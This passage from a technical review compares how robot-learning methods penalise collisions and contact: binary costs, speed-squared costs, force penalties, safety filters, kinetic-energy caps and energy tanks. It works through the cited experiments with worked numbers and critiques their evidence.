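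They justify adding up these costs by saying that "equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk". That is hard to accept for collisions, because brushing a vase and ramming a pillar both incur a cost of 1. Counting by time step can even rank two contacts in the wrong order. A robot that leans gently on a pillar for 50 steps incurs a cost of 50, while one that hits it at full speed and bounces off within one step incurs a cost of 1.

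Later benchmarks have added costs for speed, but separately from collisions. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, still assigns a cost to contact with a pillar, and limits the robot's speed in a different set of tasks. *CRAX* (2026) has one binary cost for hitting a solid obstacle and another for exceeding a speed limit. Adding these two costs does not weight a collision by its speed, because speeding through open space would incur the same cost as gently touching an obstacle.

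Binary costs are also hard to learn from because they stay at zero until a collision happens. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested two constrained learning methods in Safety Gym with a cost budget of zero, and neither reached zero violations even after training had settled. It then tried adding a cost for every step that brought the robot closer to a hazard. One method quickly reached zero violations but became much worse at its task, while the other came close to zero and still performed well. An evolutionary search then found a small extra cost function that eliminated violations in all its test environments. This approach gives the robot a signal before a collision, but it does not penalize a hard collision more than a soft one.

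Whether a collision cost is binary or weighted by speed affects how a robot explores while learning on hardware. If the robot is equally likely to hit something at 0.2 m/s and at 1.6 m/s, a binary cost gives it no reason to slow down, and any reward for progress favours the faster speed.

### A cost that grows with speed

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, designed a cost for this situation. Their robot has to collide in order to learn what a collision looks like, but it should do so slowly until its predictions are reliable. The cost of a planned sequence of actions is

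cost = task cost + P × w × v²

where v is the robot's speed, w is a weight chosen by the designer and P is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the probability of a collision. The task cost measures how far the robot is from its target velocity. At each step, the planner calculates the cost of a fixed set of action sequences, carries out the first action of the cheapest one, and plans again.

P comes from an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all learn the same prediction. Each network trains on its own random resample of the robot's experience, which repeats some events and omits others. The networks' predictions tend to be similar for situations that resemble their training data and to differ for unfamiliar ones. The program also runs each network several times with randomly chosen units switched off (dropout), which gives another measure of how much the predictions differ.

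Every run takes the camera image and the planned actions and produces a raw score y, which the logistic function L(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) turns into a probability. The pessimistic estimate is

P = L(mean score + κ × standard deviation of the scores)

where κ sets how strongly disagreement raises the estimate. The order of operations matters. If the scores range from −12 to −6, every run gives a probability below 0.3%, and the disagreement almost vanishes once the scores become probabilities. Adding the standard deviation before the conversion keeps it visible.

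For example, suppose the target speed is 1.6 m/s, the task cost is the shortfall from that speed in metres per second, w is 10 and κ is 1. In a familiar corridor, the networks all give a score of −4, so P is 1.8% and the total cost is lowest at the full 1.6 m/s. In an unfamiliar room, the mean score is again −4 but the standard deviation is 3, so P is L(−1), or 27%. If P is the same at every speed, the total cost is 1.6 − v + 2.7v², which is lowest at about 0.19 m/s. The mean score is the same in both places, so the robot slows down only because the networks disagree.

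Squaring the speed also keeps the robot from staying out of the room entirely. As v approaches zero, the collision term shrinks faster than the benefit of moving, so the best choice is to move forward slowly. If the robot hits something, the impact is gentle and provides a training example. Once the networks' predictions agree, P falls in safe places and the robot speeds up there.

### Tests on two drones and a car

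Kahn and colleagues first trained a simulated quadrotor drone to fly at 0.5 m/s past a cylindrical obstacle. Each experiment had 20 rounds of 20 flights, and they repeated it five times with different random seeds. Without the disagreement term, the drone came close to its target speed but crashed at high speed during training. Increasing κ lowered the crash speeds, but when κ was too high, the drone learned slowly and sometimes never reached the target speed.

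To test whether the drone benefited only from being more cautious everywhere, they replaced the disagreement term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 worsened performance without making training safer. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the drone flew far too slowly. The disagreement term therefore seems to have helped by making the drone cautious in the right places.

The real quadrotor, a Parrot Bebop 2, had to fly around one obstacle at a target speed of 1.6 m/s using only its camera images. It started with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes, and then trained for five rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment five times for each setting. The drone had substantially fewer collisions with κ = 2 than with κ = 0, especially at high speeds, but it took longer to approach its target speed and ended up slower.

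A pilot took over whenever a crash seemed imminent, and the program counted each intervention as a collision. Some of the recorded collisions therefore depended on the pilot's judgement, and the recorded speeds may differ from those at which the drone would have hit the obstacle.

The last test used a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car with front bumper switches and a target speed of 1.2 m/s. Nobody intervened, so it could crash at full speed. The researchers ran two experiments for each setting, each with about 15 minutes of driving. With the disagreement term, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than without it and drove about as well. By the end, both versions avoided collisions in almost 70% of runs.

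The car experiments have the cleanest measurements but provide the weakest support for the method. A 13% reduction is small, and with two runs per setting it could easily be due to chance. The simulated results are more convincing because they include five repetitions and a comparison with uniform caution.

### Why a larger weight did not help

Increasing w instead of using the disagreement term penalizes every predicted collision more heavily. When Kahn and colleagues tried this in simulation, it neither reduced the number of crashes during training nor significantly affected final performance.

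The likely explanation is that the weight multiplies the predicted probability of a collision. If the drone approaches an unfamiliar obstacle and the network wrongly predicts a probability near zero, even a large weight leaves the cost near zero. When the network correctly predicts a collision, the original weight may already be enough to make the drone slow down or turn away.

The experiment with constants supports this explanation. For small probabilities, L(y) is close to eʸ, so multiplying the weight by 10 has almost the same effect as adding 2.3 to the score. Adding 10 to the score is like multiplying the weight by about 22,000, and even that did not make training safer. The networks probably predicted almost no chance of a collision just before many of the crashes. Disagreement between networks can reveal such errors, because networks trained on different samples tend to be wrong in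 different ways.

Disagreement among the networks does not reveal all of their errors. If every network has learned the same false cue, they will agree and the robot will drive fast. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that overly optimistic uncertainty estimates could lead to catastrophic failures, and that overly pessimistic ones would make the robot permanently too cautious.

### What speed squared leaves out

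For a robot of fixed mass, kinetic energy is proportional to speed squared, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. If w is half the robot's mass, wv² is the kinetic energy in joules. Speed squared is therefore a much better indicator of a collision's severity than a count, but it describes only the robot's motion.

The table compares four collisions between a wall and a 17 kg robot, the same weight as the one used in BADGR. The last column includes only the kinetic energy from motion directed into the wall.

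| Collision | Binary cost | Speed squared | Energy into the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on at 0.1 m/s | 1 | 0.01 | 0.085 J |
| Head-on at 1 m/s | 1 | 1 | 8.5 J |
| Glancing, at 1 m/s and 10° to the wall | 1 | 1 | 0.26 J |
| Head-on at 1 m/s, carrying 17 kg of cargo | 1 | 1 | 17 J |

Leaving out mass does little harm when one unloaded vehicle learns alone, since the weight w can include it. Mass matters more for a delivery robot whose load changes, and for an arm, whose effective mass changes with posture, so its hand can have very different amounts of energy at the same speed.

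A cost that ignores direction penalizes a glancing scrape as much as a head-on crash. *Seeing Through Pixel Motion* (2024) and *Back to Newton's Laws* (2024), which both train drones in simulation, avoid this by multiplying a cost for being close to an obstacle by the speed toward it, so flying fast alongside a wall incurs only a small penalty. Neither cost requires contact. For moving obstacles, the closing speed is what matters. If a robot and a person each move at 1 m/s toward the other, they meet at 2 m/s, and the energy available for the impact is four times what it would be if the person stood still, although the square of the robot's own speed is the same in both cases.

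Speed squared also omits what the robot hit and how stiff it was. In the two-mass model, an object 100 times as stiff produces ten times the peak force at the same speed. A vase and a sandbag struck at the same speed would receive the same penalty, as would the free and clamped hands in the earlier example.

### How recent robots score collisions

Most of the navigation systems from 2025 and 2026 described here still use binary collision signals. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained wheeled robots in simulation with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 10 for any collision, then tested the policies on real robots. *RVN-Bench* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots that navigate by camera, gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a collision penalty of only 0.1, with a separate cost of 1 for constrained methods. Relative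 to the goal reward, the first system's collision penalty is ten times as large as the second's. Neither penalty depends on speed, though this matters less for Wang and colleagues because they limited their robots to 0.5 m/s.

Other designers classify collisions by what touched what. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) has separate binary penalties for hitting walls, obstacles and pedestrians, which apply whether the robot or the person it is guiding makes contact. A designer can therefore penalize hitting a pedestrian more than hitting a wall, which a single speed-squared term cannot do. For a legged robot in crawl spaces, *PPL* (2025) adds up contacts on the feet, thighs and shanks, and scores contacts on the head, body and hips separately. This lets a designer protect the more vulnerable parts, but a hard knock on the head still scores the same as a light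 one.

Researchers also still use predicted collisions, often without the 2017 paper's speed weighting or its measure of disagreement. *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that first explores freely while a network learns to predict collisions from camera images. In the second stage, the network stays fixed and its predictions guide training under a collision penalty. Collisions during free exploration do no physical damage in a simulator, but on hardware they could lead to expensive repairs.

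In *DevGRU*, Han, Kim and Kim (2026) collected collisions with a real robot. They first trained a navigation policy on about 10,000 collision-free examples, then let it drive through university buildings while a human operator recorded every collision. They calculated a safe path for each failure and added about 10,000 of these corrected examples to the training data. They also trained a separate network on yes-or-no labels to predict a collision from a single depth image. On two test routes, adding the collision data raised a score that combines success with path efficiency from 0.25 to 0.49, and also correcting the robot's position estimates raised it to 0.73. The tests counted any collision as a failure, however gentle.

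That rule helps explain why binary signals persist. If the finished robot must never touch anything, a count of collisions measures exactly what the designer wants to reduce, and simulated crashes do no damage. The case for a binary signal is weaker when the robot learns on hardware, because it will collide many times during training.

*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) describes a one-tenth-scale car that learned to race on a real indoor track, recovering from its crashes without human help. The car's reward at each step is its speed, minus a collision penalty proportional to its speed just before impact. Ending the learning episode at each crash would have added a further, hidden penalty, which their method removes.

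Their penalty is proportional to speed, so doubling the speed doubles it, while the cost in Kahn and colleagues would quadruple. In the two-mass model, peak force is proportional to speed and energy to speed squared, so the better choice depends on whether force or energy causes the damage. On this track, speed could serve as a proxy for either, because one car of fixed mass kept hitting the same flexible duct hoses that lined the course. In a kitchen, the penalty would be the same whether the robot hit a curtain, a glass door or a child's leg at a given speed.

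## Penalties on contact force

A penalty based on force can be larger for hitting a glass door than for hitting a curtain at the same speed, because the stiffer object pushes back harder. It also suits tasks that require contact. The designer still has to choose which property of the force to penalize. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe safe contact in terms of limits on the size of the force, its rate of change and its impulse. The same contacts can rank differently depending on which of these three is penalized.

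### Four formulas and two pushes

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that has to push a heavy object with 20 N. They argue that jumping from zero to 20 N in a fraction of a second is more likely to cause damage than building up to it over several seconds.

The table applies four formulas to this example. The robot reads its force sensor 20 times a second, and fₜ is the reading at step t. The sudden push reaches 20 N in one step, while the gradual push adds 0.25 N per step for 4 seconds. In the first pair of columns, each push ends as soon as it reaches 20 N. In the second pair, the robot reaches 20 N and holds it until 5 seconds after the push began.

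| Formula | Sudden, ends at 20 N | Gradual, ends at 20 N | Sudden, 5 s | Gradual, 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak force: largest fₜ | 20 N | 20 N | 20 N | 20 N |
| Force above 10 N: max(0, fₜ − 10), summed over time | 0.5 N·s | 10 N·s | 50 N·s | 20 N·s |
| Rises in force: max(0, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ), added up | 20 N | 20 N | 20 N | 20 N |
| Force summed over time (impulse) | 1 N·s | 41 N·s | 100 N·s | 61 N·s |

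Peak force is the same for both pushes, but the two formulas that sum over time depend heavily on how long the push lasts. If the task ends when the force reaches 20 N, these formulas give the sudden push a penalty 20 or 40 times smaller. A designer who penalizes summed force in such a task may therefore train the robot to jab.

Adding up the rises in force does not distinguish a gradual push from a sudden one either, because 80 small rises have the same total as one large one. The sum does penalize repeated contact, since ten taps at 5 N give 50 N of rises but a peak of only 5 N. To favour the gradual push, the formula has to penalize one large rise more than many small ones with the same total.

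### An impact penalty for a robot hand

Huang and colleagues designed a penalty with this property for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand whose 20 motors pull on tendons. They chose it partly because the tendons make it prone to wear. They call the rise in force from one step to the next an impact, m, and subtract this amount from the reward for each fingertip:

p(m) × m, where p(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(m − 2)))

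The function p is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 for small impacts, 0.5 at 2 N and close to 1 for large impacts. The penalty is 0.02 for a rise of 0.5 N, 1 for a rise of 2 N and almost 5 for a rise of 5 N. With this formula, the penalty is 20 for the sudden push to 20 N and 0.6 for the gradual one.

Huang and colleagues say the curve should ideally express the probability of damage to the robot or its environment, and that a program could learn it from actual damage. They did not have enough data for this, so they used a sigmoid and set its parameters themselves, including the 2 N midpoint, which is not based on measured damage.

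The penalty also depends on how often the robot reads its sensors. A force that climbs steadily to 20 N over one second incurs a penalty of about 20 at five readings a second, 2.4 at 20 readings and 0.5 at 100. A designer who changes the control rate has to adjust the curve or define the rise per second rather than per reading. Holding a constant force involves no rise, so the robot could press on a trapped hand indefinitely without further penalty. Huang and colleagues suggest total force and motor torque as other quantities to minimize in future work.

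### How the hand learned to avoid contact

In the first simulated task, the hand had to press a block with any fingertip until the force exceeded 5 N, which earned a reward of 1 and ended the run. Without a penalty, the hand learned the task quickly but struck the block hard. With the impact penalty, it learned to avoid all contact.

A gentle press earns a higher total than avoiding the block. If one fingertip presses straight down and adds 0.5 N per step, the penalties total about 0.24, leaving a net gain of about 0.76. Jumping to 5 N in one step gives a net loss of about 4, and avoiding the block gives zero. But the hand has to discover the gentle press by trial and error, and its early movements produce penalties before it ever earns the reward, so it learns to avoid contact.

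Huang and colleagues solved this with curiosity, a standard technique that gives the learner a bonus when its model predicts an outcome poorly. They first based the bonus on errors in predicting the hand's next state, meaning its joint positions, joint speeds and touch readings. The hand explored unusual finger positions but touched little, and it still failed to learn the pressing task.

They then gave the bonus for errors in predicting the impact penalty itself, using an ensemble of five networks. Uncertainty about the penalty encourages the hand to touch things and learn what the penalty is, whereas in the work of Kahn and colleagues, disagreement within an ensemble made a robot slow down.

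An unlimited bonus would also reward violent impacts, provided they were unexpected. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues used a second sigmoid, a, which is near 1 when the penalty is small and near 0 when it is large. The two terms together are

penalty + bonus = a × surprise + (1 − a) × penalty

where the penalty is a negative number. For a light touch, the bonus cancels most of the penalty and adds a reward for surprise. For a hard impact, almost the whole penalty remains. The bonus is zero when the penalty is zero, so the hand cannot earn it by waving its fingers in the air. Shifting the second sigmoid to accept larger penalties makes the task easier to learn but raises the average impact.

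With this bonus, the simulated hand learned to press the block as quickly as it had without any penalty, and with smaller impacts. When the hand explored without a task and its curiosity bonus was based only on its own state, its largest impact in a run was typically between 5 and 15 N. Adding the impact penalty brought this below 5 N whether the bonus was based on the hand's state or on the penalty, but the hand touched the block more with the penalty-based bonus.

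### The fragile block and the real hand

For a harder test, the researchers made the block "break" whenever the contact force rose by more than 3 N in one step. Breaking it ended the run with a reward of −0.5, while success earned 5. The hand could still reach 5 N by building up the force over two or more steps.

This time the hand failed with only the task reward. It broke the block a few times and then stayed away from it. Any early punishment for touching, not only a force penalty, can therefore make a robot avoid contact. The impact penalty helped here, probably because it is graded. The broken-block signal is the same for a 4 N impact and a 10 N one, but the penalty is smaller for the 4 N impact, which is closer to acceptable.

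The team repeated both tasks on a real Shadow Hand with a foam block, training each method for 25,000 steps with three random seeds. Because this was much shorter than the 500,000 steps in simulation, they raised the learning rate tenfold. The hand again learned fastest, and with smaller impacts, when trained with curiosity about the penalty. This method was also the most consistent on the fragile block. The hand did not learn to press the block when trained with the impact penalty alone or with curiosity about its own state.

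These experiments are good evidence that a contact penalty can stop a robot from learning and that the right kind of curiosity can fix this. They are much weaker evidence about preventing damage. The foam block never actually broke, and the rule for counting it as broken used the same quantity that the penalty was designed to reduce. The fingertip readings on the real hand were also pressure signals scaled to match the range in simulation, not calibrated forces.

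Other researchers avoid the problem by rewarding light contact directly. In the reward that Lin and colleagues used for pushing a block, the arm loses 1 point per step until the block reaches its goal, so an arm that stays away keeps losing points. The bonus for a fingertip touch and the penalty for excessive force are both 0.2, so pushing the block too hard cancels the touch bonus but is never worse than not touching it. In simulation, the touch bonus helped mostly at the start of training, while the force penalty led to a higher final success rate. The penalty may not be the only reason for the improvement, because their method also corrected the arm's actions in proportion to the measured force.

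Demonstrations can also get a robot past the stage where contact brings only penalties. *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects* (2025) combines a penalty on the stress inside an object with a curriculum, which makes training harder in stages, and 20 demonstrations per task and object. Demonstrations alone did not produce low-stress handling, even though the people who recorded them took care to keep the stress low.

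### Force thresholds in assembly

Penalizing only the force above a threshold leaves light contact free. *FORGE* (2024) uses this approach to train robots in simulation for assembly tasks such as inserting pegs. Its penalty at each step is

−β × max(0, ‖F‖ − F_th)

where ‖F‖ is the size of the contact force, F_th is the threshold and β is a weight. The policy also receives the threshold as an input, so an operator can change it without retraining. Many insertions need little force, and a low threshold is enough. For parts that need a firm push, the threshold should be higher than the insertion force on the part's datasheet.

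This kind of penalty does not guarantee that the force stays below a given limit. In *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026) used 640 simulated runs per task to test policies trained with FORGE's method, and compared the forces with a 5 N limit.

| Task | Completed | Completed within 5 N | Mean peak force | Mean force above 5 N, summed over time |
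|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 97.7% | 0.3% | 10.3 N | 2.4 N·s |
| Gear meshing | 99.8% | 0% | 15.1 N | 13.0 N·s |
| Nut threading | 97.5% | 0% | 12.5 N | 36.9 N·s |

Even with a limit of 10 N, the robot completed only 49.5% of peg runs, 11.6% of gear runs and 18.6% of nut runs without exceeding the limit. It was rewarded for finishing and could use some excess force to do so.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FORGE. The success rates and peak forces are identical under the 5 N and 10 N limits, which suggests that the researchers ran each policy once rather than giving it each limit as its threshold. If so, the test shows that the penalty did not make the policies gentle in general, but it does not show how well they would stay within a 5 N threshold.

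The ranking of the tasks also depends on the formula. Gear meshing had the highest mean peak force, but nut threading had almost three times as much excess force over time. A designer would focus on the gears to avoid cracking a part, but might focus on the nuts to reduce wear from prolonged pressing.

### Predicting force and adjusting stiffness

A penalty takes effect only after the robot has pressed too hard. *SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) added a network that predicts excessive force before the robot acts. In a task inspired by laying cables inside walls, a Franka arm had to push a 30 mm peg through a maze 50 mm wide. It had no camera, so it had to find its way by touch and push loose obstacles aside.

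The policy chose both a movement and a stiffness. The arm used an impedance controller, which makes the gripper behave as if a spring connected it to a target position. At rest, the force is roughly the spring's stiffness times the distance to the target. The policy could set the target up to 3 cm away along each axis and the stiffness between 300 and 1,000 N/m. A blocked movement along one axis would therefore produce up to 9 N at the lowest stiffness and 30 N at the highest.

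Before each action, a safety critic network estimated the risk that the force would exceed its limit. If the risk was above 0.7, a separate recovery policy chose a safer action. The critic was trained on 40,018 random movements in simulation, 185 of which exceeded the limit. Its inputs were force and torque readings but not the gripper's position, so that it could not memorize where the walls were. It discounted future violations by a factor of 0.65 per step. A certain violation one step away therefore scores 0.65, just below the recovery threshold, so the critic mainly detects violations that would result from the action the robot is about to take.

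The reward was crude. The robot lost 250 points for any collision above the force limit, which also ended the run, and earned 1,000 for reaching the exit. In simulation, a version with its stiffness fixed at 300 N/m exceeded the force limit least often, but it got stuck at the obstacles. Like the hand that avoided its block, it was gentle but failed at the task. SRL-VIC learned to stiffen in the direction of travel and stay soft sideways. It had the best ratio of successes to violations, and the final policy completed all 100 test runs without exceeding the limit.

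On the real arm, the policy succeeded in four of five trials. After retraining with noise added to its simulated readings, it succeeded in all six trials. It also handled some new wall layouts, but in one new maze it stayed within the force limit without finding the exit.

### Penalties before the real robot starts learning

Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, applied most of their safety penalties in simulation, before the robot began learning its tasks on hardware. Their robot has two arms on a wheeled base. In a rough simulator, it first learned a set of movements that affect different parts of its surroundings, without learning any particular task. The safety part of its reward was

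−0.01‖a‖² − 0.1‖a − a_prev‖² − 0.2 × [collision] − 0.05 × [excessive force]

Here a is the current action, a_prev is the previous one, and each bracket is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The first two terms penalize large and abrupt actions. The penalty for a step with excessive force is a quarter of the penalty for a step with a collision, however large the force is.

The real robot then learned to combine these movements to wipe a whiteboard, with and without an obstacle, and to sweep rubbish into a tray or a bag. It practised each task for 50 minutes, and the task rewards again penalized collisions and large forces. Since each movement lasted 50 control steps, the robot made only about 600 decisions per task.

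| Method | Successes in 40 final trials | Safety violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 33 | 5 |
| Learning from scratch on the real robot | 0 | 45 |
| Training in simulation, then fine-tuning on the real robot | 9 | 130 |

The table gives totals across the four tasks. The difference in violations is large, but it is unclear how much the force penalty contributed, because SLAC also restricted the robot to movements it had already practised and let it make far fewer decisions. Hu and colleagues removed several parts of the method in separate tests, but never the safety penalties.

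### Limiting force in the controller

A controller can keep the force low even when the policy makes a mistake. Zhu, Kang and Chen (2022), in *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation*, trained a policy in simulation to wipe ink off a whiteboard, then transferred it to a real Franka arm. The policy chose a target, stiffness and damping 60 times a second, and a faster controller converted these into joint torques 1,000 times a second. During training, the arm earned a small reward for touching the surface with less than 40 N, which encouraged it to make contact.

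The controller also protects the rest of the arm. The Franka has seven joints but needs only six to position and orient its gripper, so its elbow can move while the gripper stays in place. The controller normally uses this freedom to hold the arm in a preferred posture. When a momentum observer detects contact on the arm, the controller stops pushing toward that posture in the direction of the contact. The elbow then yields while the gripper continues wiping.

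To test this, the researchers placed a piece of black styrofoam, which the policy had never seen, on the board. The policy mistakenly sent the arm to the right, where it hit a plastic water bottle held by someone. The arm visibly squashed the bottle with an ordinary compliant controller but did not deform it with the new one. A force gauge in the same position measured about a third as much force with the new controller, and the estimated joint torque stayed below 5 N·m, compared with 10 N·m for the ordinary controller. While wiping, both controllers kept the force at the gripper far below the 40 N limit, and the new one reached a maximum of about 5 N.

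The method probably has little effect on the first few milliseconds of an impact. Zhu and colleagues set the observer's gain to 1.5 to avoid jitter. If the unit is per second, as is usual, the observer's estimate of a steady outside torque of 10 N·m would take about 110 ms to reach their detection threshold of 1.5 N·m. The free-hand collision in the earlier example lasts 8 ms. The controller is therefore better suited to reducing sustained pressing, which the impact penalty of Huang and colleagues leaves out.

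Bagci and colleagues enforce a stricter limit with a safety filter between the policy and the controller. Before each command, the filter uses the controller's current stiffness, damping and speed to calculate which movements would keep the force within the limit, then changes the command to the nearest allowed one. It also slows the gripper as it approaches a surface, to about 1 cm/s at first touch in the peg task with a 5 N limit. The best version completed between 89% and 98% of runs within 5 N, depending on the task, with mean peak forces below 2 N. Removing the speed limit reduced the share of peg-task runs completed within 5 N from 97.6% to 59.1%. All these results come from simulation and use a filtered force signal read 15 times a second, which could miss brief peaks.

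The policies themselves did not learn to make gentle contact. The filter altered at least 94% of their commands, and when the researchers removed it, fewer than 1% of runs succeeded within the limit. Such a policy depends on the filter working every time, whereas a policy trained with a penalty may still be somewhat gentle if a protective layer fails.

### Force in large robot models

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Several projects in 2026 improved these models with force readings or safety costs, but none combined the two by penalizing measured force.

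In *ForceRFT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left a large model unchanged and trained a small network on a real robot to correct the model's movements. The small network took the force at the wrist and its recent change as inputs. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so the robot received the same reward for forcing a plug into its socket as for easing it in. *Never Too Late for Force* (2026) also uses force as an input. It describes how small deviations from recorded behaviour can change the forces sharply. In all three of its tasks, training on the live robot worked better than training only on recordings.

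*SafeDojo* (2026) adds a safety cost equal to the predicted probability of touching an obstacle. The model trains inside a video simulator that generates the likely results of its actions, so it can learn from collisions without causing real ones. On the benchmark's first level, the method raised the rate of success without collisions by 8.25 percentage points over the best alternative. The cost does not distinguish a light brush from a hard blow, and changing that would be hard because the system learns from images and contact labels, not forces.

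Force penalties can still shape such a robot indirectly. *Gentle Manipulation Policy Learning via Demonstrations from VLM Planned Atomic Skills* (2025) uses them to train simple skills such as lifting, which then provide demonstrations for a broader policy. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) trains a low-level policy with a penalty on excess force, modelled on the one in FORGE. This policy adjusts the joint targets while a separate system supplies the task command. That system could in principle be a large model that has learned nothing about force. Training the large model on force would require more data about contacts that go wrong, and detailed records of failures and near misses are scarce, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

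## Limits on energy and power

Contact force appears only once the robot touches something, and its first peak can follow within milliseconds. The arm has kinetic energy before contact, so a program can calculate that energy at every step from the arm's speed and effective mass, and slow the arm down before it reaches anyone.

Designers also like energy limits because a single limit can cover many kinds of contact. Zanella and colleagues note that energy combines the size and duration of a force in one number, and could serve as a global limit without a detailed model of each contact. A designer could apply the same 0.3 J limit to a knock from the gripper and a shove from the elbow.

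The designer has to choose an energy budget to suit the body part the robot might hit, because the same force limit allows more energy for a softer part. In the spring model of a collision, a body part with stiffness k stores energy F²/2k under a force F. A limit of 50 N therefore allows 0.017 J for a hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, but 0.05 J for a chest with a stiffness of 25 N/mm.

The budget also depends on whether the body part can move away. A free hand absorbs only part of the arm's kinetic energy. If the flesh may absorb at most Uₘₐₓ, the arm may carry

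Kₘₐₓ = Uₘₐₓ (mᵣ + mₕ) / mₕ

A 3 kg arm may have kinetic energy of up to six times Uₘₐₓ when it hits a free 0.6 kg hand, but only Uₘₐₓ if the hand is clamped. Some designers limit the arm's total kinetic energy to Uₘₐₓ at all times, which treats every contact as clamped. Zanella and colleagues consider this needlessly restrictive as a general rule, but it is the safer choice for a robot that cannot tell whether a hand is clamped.

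### Capping kinetic energy with a safety filter

The filter in ContactRL, the system that picks small objects from a person's palm, is a simple example. Mulkana and colleagues set the energy limit at 0.30 J and the moving mass at 0.93 kg. Every 4 ms, the filter goes through three steps:

1. It converts the displacement chosen by the policy into a velocity and smooths it with a 25 Hz low-pass filter.
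2. It calculates the highest allowed speed, √(2E/m) = √(2 × 0.30 / 0.93), or 0.80 m/s.
3. It passes a slower command unchanged, and scales a faster one down to 0.80 m/s in the same direction.

A command of 1.2 m/s would give the gripper 0.67 J. After scaling, it gives 0.30 J.

The theory behind this filter is the control barrier function, a quantity that stays positive as long as the robot is within its limit. Here it is the unused energy, h = Eₘₐₓ − ½mv². The filter requires

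m v·a ≤ αh

where a is the acceleration and α is a constant. The left side is the rate at which kinetic energy grows. With α = 10 per second and 0.1 J unused, the energy may grow by at most 1 W. At the limit, h is zero and the energy may not grow at all.

Because Mulkana and colleagues use a fixed mass, their energy cap is equivalent to a speed limit of 0.80 m/s. Their published algorithm checks the commanded speed, not the measured speed, against this limit, so it relies on the arm following its commands closely.

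SARA shield, a more elaborate filter by Thumm and colleagues, changes the cap with the situation. At each control step, it adds a braking manoeuvre to the next intended movement and calculates every position that the robot and the person could reach before the robot stops, assuming that no body part moves faster than 1.6 m/s. Wherever the two could meet, it checks whether the robot could trap the person against a table, a wall or another part of the arm. It then compares the arm's energy with a budget for the body part involved, the type of contact and the tool shape. If any part of the plan exceeds its budget, the robot carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

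The energy limit for contact with a hand is 0.49 J for a blunt tool. For a sharp edge, it is 0.375 J if the hand is free and 0.02 J if it is clamped. At an effective mass of 4.26 kg, calculated for one contact point on a robot arm, these limits allow speeds of 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10 m/s respectively.

To measure lost productivity, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks beside a stationary robot, then simulated how far the robot would have got through its own task. With SARA shield and a blunt tool, the robot covered 93% of the path it would have covered without protection, compared with 82% when it had to treat every contact as clamped and 59% when it had to stop before any contact was possible. Distinguishing free contacts from clamped ones helped because most of the possible contacts were free.

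They also drove the real arm into a force-measuring device that imitated five body parts, with four tool shapes and five impacts per combination. None of the forces exceeded the limits they had calculated from the energy budgets, which is good evidence that the budgets keep forces within those limits in clamped impacts.

Their test for free contacts is weaker. The arm hit a pendulum, and they calculated the energy from the height of its swing. A pendulum receives at most the energy the robot had, and usually less, so they are wrong to state that the robot's energy cannot exceed the pendulum's. Even in a perfectly elastic collision, the lightest pendulum they used would take only about two thirds of the robot's energy. The test therefore limits only the energy the pendulum received.

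The guarantee also assumes that people do not move into a harmful contact. It covers only the first impact, so a separate reaction has to stop the arm from pressing afterwards.

### Energy tanks

A kinetic-energy cap requires an estimate of the arm's mass. An energy tank avoids this by tracking the energy that the controller puts into the motion. Since power is force times speed, the program multiplies the commanded force by the measured velocity and the length of the time step, then subtracts the result from a stored energy budget.

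Suppose a 3 kg arm starts at rest with 0.375 J in its energy tank, and the controller pushes it forward with 5 N. After 5 cm, the controller has used 0.25 J and the tank holds 0.125 J. After 7.5 cm, the tank is empty and the arm is moving at 0.5 m/s. If the controller then brakes with 5 N, the arm stops after another 7.5 cm and the tank is full again. Without friction or outside forces, the kinetic energy and the tank's contents always add up to 0.375 J.

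*On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (Califano, Rashad and colleagues, 2022) describes a basic version in which the program sets the commanded force to zero when the tank runs out, unless the command would return energy to the tank. The arm then keeps moving at the speed it already has. Abrupt switching can make the commands chatter, so some versions reduce the force gradually.

The program may also add energy to the tank that the arm's damping has removed from the motion, or a supervising program may add energy when the task needs it. Repeated refilling can build up a dangerous reserve, so many designers have the program discard any energy above a set level.

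Benzi and colleagues used a tank to cap the arm's kinetic energy. If the arm starts at rest, they fill the tank with the permitted energy plus a reserve that the controller may not use. When the energy in the tank nears the reserve level, the program scales the command down but keeps its direction. Raising or lowering the reserve changes the cap while the robot is working. In their simulation, the tank started at 5.0 J with a reserve of 3.4 J, which set the cap at 1.6 J for possible contact with the chest. Lowering the reserve to 2.5 J raised the cap to 2.5 J for the shoulders.

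In both phases, the arm moved faster than the speed limits calculated from the safety specification, partly because its energy limit was looser. The chest's speed limit was based on a force of 140 N, which corresponds to 0.39 J by the paper's own formula, but the tank was given four times as much energy. Late in the movement, the arm reached its energy limit while still below the permitted speed, because its posture and the movement of its other joints also contributed energy. A speed limit for the gripper alone would therefore have let the arm exceed its energy limit.

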